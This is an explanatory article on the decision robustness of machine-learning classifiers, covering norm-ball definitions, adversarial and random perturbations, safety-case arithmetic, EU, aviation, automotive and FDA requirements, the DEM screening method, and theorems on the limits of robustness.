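# Decision robustness of machine-learning classifiers in safety-critical use

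## What it means for a decision to be robust

A machine-learning classifier's decision is robust if its output class stays the same under every change to the input in a stated set. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malignant" for a skin image. Developers fit it to labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and they usually judge it by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. A classifier with high clean accuracy may still change its output when an input changes slightly.

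Robustness concerns two kinds of change to an input. An adversarial perturbation is a change below a stated size that someone chooses in order to flip the decision. A class-preserving perturbation may be of any size as long as the true class stays the same, as when a stop sign is rotated or a threat is paraphrased. Research on evading classifiers began with spam filters. It grew sharply after Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for a correctly classified input that a carefully chosen perturbation turns into an error, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) recount in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) attribute the surge of interest to pairs of images that classifiers labelled differently even though people could see no real difference between them.

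### Scores, boundaries and the true class

Most classifiers compute a score f_i(x) for each class i on input x and output the class F(x) with the highest score. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls the set of inputs on which class i scores highest the decision region of class i. The decision boundary separates these regions. The score margin is the score of the output class minus the highest score among the other classes, and it shrinks to zero at the boundary. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) instead subtract the true class's score from the highest score among the other classes, so a value of zero or more means that an attack has succeeded.

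The margin is a distance between scores, not between inputs. The faster the scores change with the input, the smaller the input change that can eliminate a margin of 0.5.

Whether a decision is correct is a separate question, and answering it requires a source of truth. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) assumes a labelling oracle O, a function that gives every possible input its true class, or a "garbage class" if the input belongs to none, like random static in a task about handwritten digits. In practice, a panel of people or experts stands in for O. The oracle covers far more inputs than any dataset, because people can agree on the label of an image that no camera would ever record.

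### How far an input may move

A norm turns the difference between two inputs into a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, which for an image means any one pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. It can stay small when many pixels change slightly. Both norms are standard in attack research, although *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that no such metric matches human perception perfectly.

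All inputs within distance ε of x make up the norm ball of radius ε around x. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier ε-locally-robust at x if it outputs the same class throughout that ball:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies F(x) = F(x′), for every x′.

The robustness radius at an input x is the largest ε for which the classifier makes the same decision at every point within distance ε of x. It equals the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary. A certificate is a guarantee that the decision is constant over a stated set of inputs, often a ball around x.

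Local robustness concerns one input. Robust risk describes a classifier's behaviour on a whole stream of inputs. It is the probability that an input drawn from the data has at least one allowed change that makes the output differ from the input's true label. Nobody can try every point in a ball, so published figures give upper and lower bounds on the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed change. Robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, is an upper bound because a better attack may find more failures. Certified accuracy, the share classified correctly with a proof or statistical guarantee that no allowed change flips the decision, is a lower bound because a decision may be stable without anyone being able to prove it. Adversarial training, the most common way to raise these figures, trains the classifier on inputs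 that an attack has altered.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an adversary knows and can change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of attacker knowledge, from the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model's internals and training data, to the black-box setting, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and read the labels, perhaps a limited number of times. An attacker with no access to the model must prepare the altered input without testing it on that model, for instance by using a substitute. Attackers' goals also differ, since an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack requires a particular one.

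The changes an attacker may make depend on how the classifier is used. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture heavily or re-film it from a television screen, because the viewers are on the pirate's side and only want to see the fight. A small norm ball does not include such large changes. Some other attacks work only if a person comparing the altered input with the original can see no difference.

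Local robustness means that no input in the ball changes the classifier's decision, so it protects against every attacker confined to the ball, however well informed. A classifier can withstand every feasible attack within the ball without being locally robust because, as Diochnos and colleagues point out, there may be a decision-changing input that no attacker could feasibly compute.

### A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs

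The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simple classifier with two classes and a single score, which is a weighted sum of 1,000 input values plus a constant. The classifier outputs class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. Suppose some of the weights are 0.01 and the rest are -0.01, and the score on a given input is 0.5.

Suppose the adversary may change each value by at most ε, which is the L-infinity limit. The adversary lowers the score most by changing every value by the full ε in whichever direction reduces the score. Each change lowers the score by 0.01ε, so all 1,000 lower it by 10ε. The 10 is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. The decision flips once 10ε passes 0.5, so the L-infinity radius is 0.5/10 = 0.05. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) derives a formula of the same form for linear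 models, with the L1 norm taken over a projection of the weights.

Under an L2 limit of ε, the most damaging change is along the weight vector. It lowers the score by ε times the vector's Euclidean length, which is 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.316, so the L2 radius is 0.5/0.316, or about 1.58. A change of 0.05 in each of 1,000 values has Euclidean length 0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.58. The L∞ radius of 0.05 and the L2 radius of 1.58 therefore describe the same attack despite looking very different, and neither can be interpreted without knowing its norm.

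No single value matters much here, since an adversary who could alter only one would have to move it by 50 to change the decision. The weakness comes from the combined effect of a thousand negligible changes, and it gets worse as the number of values grows. With 100,000 values and the same weights and score, the L-infinity radius would be 0.0005.

A classifier can be perfectly accurate without being robust. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, construct a task in which each image contains one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness gets every image right. Yet in a 5 by 5 image with a = 0.01, an L2 change of 0.05 is enough to move the image to the decision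 boundary, while the line is about 1 in brightness. They show that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy on this task is more robust. A person would look at the direction of the line, and changing that would visibly alter the image.

### Unchanged, correct, or matching the oracle

Papers on robustness often conflate three requirements. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish them by what the decision on the altered input x′ must agree with.

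| Requirement | It fails if some allowed x′ has | Labels needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is unchanged | F(x′) ≠ F(x) | none |
| The decision is correct for the original | F(x′) ≠ O(x) | the true class of x |
| The decision matches the oracle | F(x′) ≠ O(x′) | the true class of every x′ |

A classifier that outputs "benign" for every skin image meets the first requirement at any radius and under any norm, but it is useless, as Fawzi and colleagues note in passing. A robustness figure is therefore almost uninformative without an accuracy figure. The second requirement excludes this classifier because it misclassifies every malignant image even before anyone alters it.

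The three requirements coincide under two conditions given by Diochnos and colleagues: the classifier is right about the original input, and no allowed change alters the true class. Both conditions are often reasonable for photographs and invisible changes. When the second fails, the requirements can give opposite results on every input. Gourdeau and colleagues use the example of parity functions, in which the class depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true class. A classifier that computes the function exactly never makes a mistake, but it fails the first two requirements on every input at a radius of one bit, while meeting the third everywhere.

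The opposite can also happen. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" only when twenty particular switches are all on, but the correct answer is "yes" whenever two of those twenty are on. For random settings of the switches, the formula of Diochnos and colleagues gives an average of about ten flips to change the classifier's answer, which sounds robust. But an adversary needs only about one flip on average to make the answer wrong, because turning on those two switches makes the correct answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

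Both groups of theorists prefer the third requirement, and in principle they are right, because a classifier is meant to give the true class of its input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that in the extreme case where the allowed changes cover the whole input space, a constant function best satisfies the second requirement, while the true labelling best satisfies the third.

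The third requirement needs a label for every altered input, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets it aside as typically not measurable. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both use the second requirement, which needs only the labels that come with the test set. The second is a sound substitute for the third while the allowed changes are too small to alter the true class, but it is misleading when they are large enough to do so.

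### Over-sensitivity and over-invariance

A decision can fail to match the oracle in two opposite ways. It is over-sensitive if it changes when the true class does not, and over-invariant if it stays the same when the true class changes. Tramèr and colleagues define both formally, starting from an input x that the classifier gets right, so that F(x) = O(x).

An ε-bounded sensitivity adversarial example is an input x* with

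- F(x*) ≠ F(x), and
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

An ε-bounded invariance adversarial example is an input x* with

- F(x*) = F(x),
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), where O(x*) is a real class and not the garbage class, and
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The first definition leaves out the oracle's label for x*. It captures over-sensitivity only under the assumption that every input in the ball has the same class as x. The second definition needs its size limit because, without it, any ordinary picture of an 8 that the classifier mistakes for a 3 would count as an invariance example for every 3 in the test set.

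Which of the two failures applies depends on the distance from x to the nearest input that truly belongs to another class. Tramèr and colleagues write this distance as ε*(x). While ε is below ε*(x), the decision should be constant over the ball. Once ε exceeds ε*(x), the ball contains an input of another class, and a classifier that is constant over the ball must get that input wrong, so a certificate at such a radius proves an error. Yet an over-invariant decision passes the first two requirements in the table, so robust accuracy counts it as a success, and training that reduces over-sensitivity can increase over-invariance unnoticed.

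### Every change or most changes, one input or all of them

The definitions so far are worst-case, so even one input in the ball that changes the decision counts as a failure. Probabilistic robustness instead measures how likely a random change is to leave the decision the same. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it at an input x as the probability that F(x′) = F(x), where x′ is x after a random change drawn from a stated distribution within a given radius.

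If each of the 1,000 values in the linear example moves up or down at random by slightly more than 0.05, the decision flips only when every move is in the adversary's chosen direction. The probability of that is one in 2 to the power 1,000, so at that radius the decision fails the worst-case test but is almost certain to survive random noise. Fawzi and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers and changes measured in the L2 norm, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial changes by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

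Trained networks show the same split. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy was 94.85%, but its robust accuracy was 0% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. Under uniform random noise of radius 0.03, correct decisions stayed correct 97.64% of the time. That figure fell to 47.07% at radius 0.12, and to 30.6% with Gaussian noise at the same radius.

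Zhao assigns worst-case robustness to security, where an attacker is looking for the flaw, and probabilistic robustness to reliability in benign settings, where keeping the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold is enough. This division is sensible if the assumed noise resembles what the sensor will encounter. A safety argument based on the 97.64% figure for uniform noise does not apply to attacks and has little relevance to fog.

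Robustness at one input also differs from robustness everywhere. A classifier can be locally robust at every input only if it assigns them all to the same class, which makes it useless. Any other classifier assigns some input to class A and another to class B. Somewhere on the straight line between them the output switches, and inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that proofs of local robustness at selected points do not establish robustness at all points.

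Leino and colleagues avoid the obstacle by letting the classifier decline to answer. They call a classifier ε-globally-robust if any two inputs within ε of each other either receive the same class or include at least one refusal. A strip of refused inputs then separates regions of different classes. A classifier that refused every input would also meet this definition, so accuracy must again be considered alongside robustness. Other authors define the term differently, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness. A paper's claim that a model is "robust" is nearly always based on local results averaged over a test set.

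### A shift of one pixel

Ideally, a decision would stay the same under every class-preserving change. For an input x, these changes can produce any x′ with O(x′) = O(x), which is the whole class. A classifier that was constant on each class, and right about one member of each, would be right about every input. Nobody can test for that, so researchers choose a smaller set, and most have chosen a small norm ball around x.

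Such a ball leaves out some of the mildest changes, such as shifting an image by one pixel. If the left half of a 224 by 224 greyscale image is black (brightness 0) and the right half is white (brightness 1), shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column of 224 pixels from white to black and changes nothing else. The change has an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of √224, about 15. A usual L-infinity limit for images of this size is 4/255, or roughly 0.016, so the shift is about 64 times the limit.

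A sharp edge is an extreme case, and a blurred one would give smaller numbers, but the effect is general. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) observes that people usually see a slightly rotated or shifted image as similar to the original, even though the change can be large in such norms. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots both norms for a handwritten digit as it slides across the frame, and neither curve is close to the flat, near-zero one that a good measure of similarity would give.

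Enlarging the ball does not help, because a larger ball can include images that belong to a different class. An L-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every possible greyscale image. An L2 ball of radius 15 allows a 15 by 15 patch to change from black to white, which is enough to erase a small object. Tramèr and colleagues show a colour photograph of a goldfinch in which an L2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every input lies closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. They prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because it would allow perfect classification by comparing each new input with labelled examples.

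For larger changes, researchers therefore usually describe the allowed set by the transformation that produces it. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* describes each change by a rotation angle and two shifts, and searches over those three numbers instead of over pixels. Setting the permitted range then requires judging which changes leave the oracle's label the same, which depends on the task. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9.

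## Why safety-critical uses ask for it

A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Before such a system enters service, its engineers have to show that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Testing alone can seldom show this for a classifier.

### From a hazard to a tolerable error rate

A safety argument starts from a hazard, an event that could cause harm, and works back to the parts of the system that could bring it about. Suppose the hazard is a self-driving car crossing a junction without stopping. One possible cause is a classifier that outputs "speed limit" for a stop sign. This error leads to a collision only if nothing else in the car catches it and another vehicle is crossing.

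These conditions determine how often the classifier may be wrong. If the designers accept one collision in a billion approaches to a stop sign and estimate that one misread sign in a hundred ends in a collision, the classifier can misread at most one sign in ten million. If better safeguards cut collisions to one in 10,000 misread signs, it can misread up to one sign in 100,000.

Aircraft makers follow the same steps formally under ARP-4754, a set of guidelines for developing civil aircraft that Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) describe in *DEM*. Safety engineers set a permissible probability of failure for each subsystem, and the designers must show that the subsystem stays within it. For failures that must be "extremely improbable", aviation authorities accept up to 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. DO-178, the established guidelines for airborne software, grades software from level E up to level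 A, which applies where a failure may kill. Katz and colleagues report that researchers had discussed certifying neural networks to levels D and C, but that no network had reached level A.

### Thirty million clean tests

The direct way to show a low error rate is to run the classifier on n inputs drawn independently from the conditions of use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

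(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing a rate below one in ten million therefore takes about 30 million tests without a failure, each with a reliable label. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the number of tests needed to about 47 million. Correctly classifying all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would show only that a classifier's failure rate on similar images is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the target.

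The aviation figure is much harder to demonstrate. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. Retraining the network produces a different classifier, so strictly the count starts again.

Error rates per decision are easy to confuse with error rates per hour. A classifier that processes ten camera images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so at one error in ten million decisions it errs about once every 280 hours. Designers usually combine several images before the car acts, which helps only if the classifier doesn't make the same error on all of them.

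### Where the calculation fails

The 3/n bound holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, but an adversary deliberately searches for a failure. For the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, testing thirty million random changes just beyond the robustness radius would almost certainly reveal no failure, yet an adversary who knows the weights can flip the decision every time with a change of that size. Safety against such an adversary depends on whether a failing input exists within reach, and hardly at all on the share of inputs that fail.

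Conditions can also shift after testing. Suppose fog accounts for 1% of driving but is missing from the test data, and the classifier misreads one in ten signs in fog. Fog alone then causes one error per thousand signs, 10,000 times the tolerable rate, no matter how many clear-weather tests the classifier passed.

The tests must also be independent, but frames from the same video are not. If the 300 frames of a ten-second clip all pass or fail together, thirty million frames amount to 100,000 tests, and the bound rises to 3 in 100,000.

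Correlation between errors matters again in service, because every car in a fleet may run the same model. If a million cars each have a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous error on a given day, and the errors are independent, about one car fails each day. If the cars instead share a flaw that is triggered in all of them at once, perhaps by a faulty software update, there are no failures on almost every day, but on a rare day all million cars fail. Both patterns average one failure a day, but three months without a failure would be strong evidence against the first and almost no evidence against the second.

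A certificate helps because it guarantees that no change within a stated set will alter the classifier's decision. An adversary therefore can't find one that does, and engineers don't have to estimate how often each change will occur. But a certificate covers only a single decision, so the usual statistical limits still apply when engineers use certified accuracy to predict performance on new inputs.

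### Would anyone attack this way?

Gilmer and colleagues objected to much of the research on small perturbations because an attacker often has easier ways to cause harm. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. They are right about an attacker who wants one crash at one junction and does not mind leaving evidence. Cars need some defence against missing signs anyway, because wind and lorries also bring signs down. A map of where the signs stand would help against both missing and altered signs.

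An altered sign has advantages for some attackers, though. People soon report a missing sign, but an altered one that they can still read may stay up for months. The alteration could also affect every passing car that runs the same model, without human drivers noticing.

The objection is weakest where the attacker needs the object to keep working. A smuggler has to get the knife itself through the baggage scanner, and malware has to run after its author has disguised it. For these attackers, fooling the classifier is the direct route. Medicine has cases of both kinds. Someone who can alter a scan in a hospital's archive can probably alter the written diagnosis too, but a clinic that sends images to an insurer's automated claims system may control only the images.

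Redundancy protects against errors only to the extent that the channels fail independently. Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 decisions fail together once in 100 million if their failures are independent. If even 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, joint failures happen about once in a million decisions, a hundred times as often. Two cameras feeding the same model share most causes of failure. A camera and a radar share far fewer, so the pair is a good defence against missing an obstacle, but it does little to prevent misreading a stop sign, because radar cannot read signs.

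Many changes to a classifier's input happen without an attacker. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe test tools from the French research programme Confiance.ai that imitate the faults of real cameras. Electrical interference and heat add noise to the image, vibration blurs it, a failing sensor loses pixels or whole lines, and the focus drifts. Fog and snow degrade the picture before it reaches the lens, and they can affect every camera on the vehicle at once.

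Awadid and Robert's procedure starts with a requirement that sets the largest tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a stated intensity of change. Engineers apply the change to the test set and compare the results with those on unaltered data. If the deviation is slightly too large, they may reduce the intensity until the model passes. This shows the range in which the model is acceptable, but a model that passes only at a lower intensity has still failed the original requirement. Confiance.ai's partners have used the procedure on tasks such as weld inspection, but the results are confidential.

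### What rules and standards require

The broadest legal requirement is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page covers faults and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and allows redundancy as a way to achieve this. It would also cover fog and rotation, although it mentions neither. Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including adversarial examples. It sets no size limit, so it covers large changes as well as small ones.

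Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. It requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but does not require robustness figures. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in these provisions and offer their analysis to the people drafting standards and measurement methods. One draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, deals with the cybersecurity of AI systems. It covers adversarial examples and includes criteria for deciding whether a countermeasure achieves its aim. The standards bodies submitted it for enquiry in May 2026 and have not yet published it.

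Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission may limit Article 15 for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

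Cars and aircraft are on a separate list within Annex I, and the 2026 regulation moved machinery there too. Article 15 does not apply directly to products on this list, but the authorities that write each sector's rules have to take the Act's requirements into account.

In aviation those rules come largely from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose guidance is more specific about tests. The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning sets two relevant objectives for a trained model. The model should be stable under expected input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, across all the conditions in which the system will operate, and it should be robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. The applicant should also test inputs from outside the intended conditions and "adversarial" cases, which EASA defines as ones that do not follow from the requirements but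 may still affect the expected behaviour. This definition covers much more than small perturbations under a norm.

EASA calls formal methods promising, but notes that they appear to be limited to local evaluations. It suggests using optimisation tools to imitate an adversary, then retraining the model on the inputs these tools find. Engineers should repeat the stability and adverse-condition checks after converting the model to run on aircraft hardware, but the list of cases for the repeat checks omits adversarial ones. The stability and robustness objectives set no pass mark. The applicant uses the measured performance in the safety assessment, so the threshold depends on the hazard.

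This guidance is still developing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation. A third issue of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, was open for comment until 12 August 2026. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still listed both the specifications and the third issue as proposals.

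The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is more general. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The properties it covers include stability, which for a classifier amounts to decision robustness. The standard prescribes no radius, and the user chooses the set of inputs, which can cover small perturbations or larger ones that preserve the class.

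ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses unsafe behaviour of road vehicles caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in an AI component. A misread stop sign in fog is an example of an inadequate output. The tolerable rate of such outputs comes from the vehicle's safety analysis. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity. United Nations negotiators are also working on a reference document about AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments on AI-09-06 (consolidated reference document)* (2026), France supported keeping "adversarial input manipulation" in the document's table of risks.

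In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. Its cybersecurity section includes model evasion, in which someone alters an input to cause a wrong classification. The draft relies mainly on representative data to address natural variation. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, said developers should validate algorithms in the population that will use them. The draft sets no minimum robustness figure and, according to the FDA's notice, is neither final nor for implementation. The FDA placed the final version in the lower of two priority groups on its list of planned guidance for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is again among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

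### Screening single decisions in an aircraft

None of these documents explains how to turn a robustness measurement into a failure rate. Katz and colleagues try to do so for aerospace with a method called DEM. It evaluates each output separately instead of certifying the whole network, and it passes doubtful outputs to a person.

For each input, DEM takes these steps:

1. It runs the network and records the output class.
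2. It generates 1,000 random variations of the input within an L-infinity distance ε.
3. It runs the network on each variation and counts how many receive the same class.
4. It accepts the output if the count is above a threshold, and otherwise flags it.

The idea is that a correctly classified input usually lies in a region where the network gives the same answer almost everywhere, while an adversarial input lies in a small pocket surrounded by other answers. The number of matches among sampled points is evidence about the region, but it doesn't prove that every point there receives the same class. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 matches out of 1,000 show only that fewer than about 0.3% of the points in the region receive another class.

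Katz and colleagues set ε and the threshold separately for each class. They tried 150 values of ε on a calibration set of genuine and attacked images and kept the combination with the best score. They weighted the score 0.7 for catching attacked images and 0.3 for accepting genuine ones, because they consider a missed attack the worse mistake.

DEM was tested on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, using attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.005. On one, a ResNet, DEM caught between 88% and 99% of the attacked images, depending on the class. An earlier detector called LID, which examines the network's internal activity, caught between 43% and 57%. DEM was less reliable on genuine images. It accepted 99% of the frogs but only 51% of the cats, so a person would have to check about half of the correct "cat" decisions.

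In a certification case, the share of errors that DEM misses would be one factor in a product:

dangerous failures per hour = wrong decisions per hour × share that DEM accepts × share of accepted errors that cause the dangerous failure.

DEM accepted about 1% of the attacked images of frogs, its best class. At that rate, a system could meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour only if wrong decisions that would lead to disaster if accepted arose no more than once in ten million hours. Katz and colleagues write that the success rates in some classes are high enough for aerospace requirements, though they concede that the overall results are not. The claim about single classes is hard to support. The frog result rests on 452 attacked images, and even if DEM had caught all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 0.7%.

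The experiment also leaves out the errors that would occur most often on an aircraft. Katz and colleagues removed every image that the networks misclassified without an attack, about 12% of the test set for the ResNet and 16% for the other network, so the published miss rates do not apply to ordinary mistakes. The evaluation used the same attack method as the calibration, and none of the attacks was designed to evade DEM. An attacker who knew about the screening could look for an altered input whose neighbours also receive the wrong class, which DEM would accept.

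## What theorems say about the limits of robustness

The tests described so far examine one classifier at a time, so a failure may only mean that engineers need a better one. A theorem can cover every possible classifier. Some theorems prove that no classifier can resist changes of a certain size, while others prove that robust classifiers exist. These results don't contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions about the images.

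### Why most of a class lies near its boundary

The negative results rely on concentration of measure, a property of spaces with many dimensions. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel. Suppose a classifier outputs "bright" if at least half the pixels are white and "dark" otherwise. Across all possible images, the number of white pixels averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. About 95% of images therefore have between 4,900 and 5,100 white pixels, and changing about 100 pixels, or 1% of the image, is enough to change the decision on any of them. For images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the same calculation gives 0.1%.

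A cleverer classifier cannot do much better, because of isoperimetric inequalities. These give the least amount by which a set must grow when it takes in everything within a certain distance. On a sphere, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the sets that grow least are round caps. If half of an ordinary globe of radius 1 takes in everything within 0.1 of its edge, its share of the surface rises from 50% to 55%. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same step takes in all but about one part in seven million. This follows from a formula used by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

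The argument for an arbitrary classifier has five steps:

1. Take a class that contains at most half of all possible images.
2. Call an image in it safe if no change of k pixels or fewer takes it out of the class.
3. Add to the safe images every image within k pixels of one of them. By the definition of "safe", all of these also belong to the class.
4. By the isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged set is many times the size of the original one.
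5. Since the enlarged set still fits inside the class, the safe images can make up only a small part of the class.

### A bound for every image classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, turn this argument into a theorem about images of n by n pixels with h colour channels. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. At most one class can be larger than that. For any c > 0 and any interesting class, the share of images that resist every change of size

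(2 + c√h · n)^(1/max(p,1))

in the Lp norm is less than 2e^(−2c²). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes and L0 is the number of changed values. For any fixed share, the required change is therefore of order n in L0 and L1, and of order √n in L2.

With c = 1.63, the share is 1%. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, an adversary can change the decision on at least 99% of any interesting class by altering about 634 of the 150,528 values. The L2 size of this change is at most 25. Two random images of this kind are typically about 158 apart, and that distance grows in proportion to n. Making the images four times as wide and high quadruples the distance but only doubles the size of the change required.

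Finer shades of colour lower the L2 figure further. A second theorem by Dai and Gifford includes b, the number of bits per value, and gives a size of about 3.3 + 2n√h/2^b for the same 99%. With the usual eight bits, this is 6.3 for the 224-pixel images. As b grows, the second term approaches zero, so the required change depends less and less on the size of the image.

The L-infinity norm is an exception. A classifier that only checks whether one value in the image is above 0.5 is easy to fool in L2, because changing that value by 0.5 is always enough. In L-infinity that is a very large change, and half of all images need one larger than 0.25. So no theorem covering every classifier can guarantee that small L-infinity changes are enough to fool it on almost all images. Shafahi and colleagues also find their own bound weak in this norm, which attack experiments use most.

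Dai and Gifford's theorem gives every possible image equal weight, and almost all possible images look like static rather than photographs. A classifier could therefore be robust on every photograph of a cat even if a small change would flip its decision on nearly every image it calls "cat".

The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who labels each image on a screen or leaves it unlabelled. If the person leaves static unlabelled, the labelled images are an interesting class, so small changes can make most of them meaningless. In one illustration, adding a faint line drawing of a parachute turns static into a picture of a parachute. The drawing is small in L0 and L1, but a person who changes the label is right to do so. The theorem covers changes in the decision, whether or not the true class also changes.

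### Classes that fill little of the space

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem takes the data into account. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, on a scale where images of pure random noise have density 1. If a classifier assigns this class to at most half of the space, then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of a different decision, with probability at least

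1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If the class is spread evenly over the whole space, U is 1, and at ε = 1 fewer than 0.03% of its images are safe. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take only the lower half of its range, U is 2 to the power 3,072, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4. A change of that size is not small, because two random points in the space are only about 22.6 apart. Real photographs are much more restricted than the images in this example, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

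High dimension alone does not make a class vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues show this with MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Replacing each pixel with a 2-by-2 block of copies quadruples the number of dimensions. This doubles the L2 size of each image, and they prove that it also doubles the L2 change needed to defeat every classifier, so the enlarged digits are no more vulnerable. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than classifiers for the enlarged digits, although the two kinds of image have almost the same number of values. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class.

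Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the input space. Suppose inputs have D values, scaled so that the input space has radius 1, and a classifier's robust risk at L2 radius ε is at most δ. Then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·e^(−Dε), where C is the volume the classifier assigns to that class. For D = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this set occupies less than one part in 20 trillion of the volume assigned to the class.

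Two classes could be concentrated in the same place, so concentration alone does not guarantee a robust classifier. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must have a small set that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Suppose a classifier outputs each class throughout the ε-neighbourhood of that class's set, after any overlaps are removed. Its robust risk is then at most δ + γ.

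They give an example on a sphere in any number of dimensions. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P, with every distance up to that limit equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes perfectly, and a change of 0.01 can flip the classification of only the tenth of class 1 closest to the boundary. Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous here because the density of class 1 is infinite at P.

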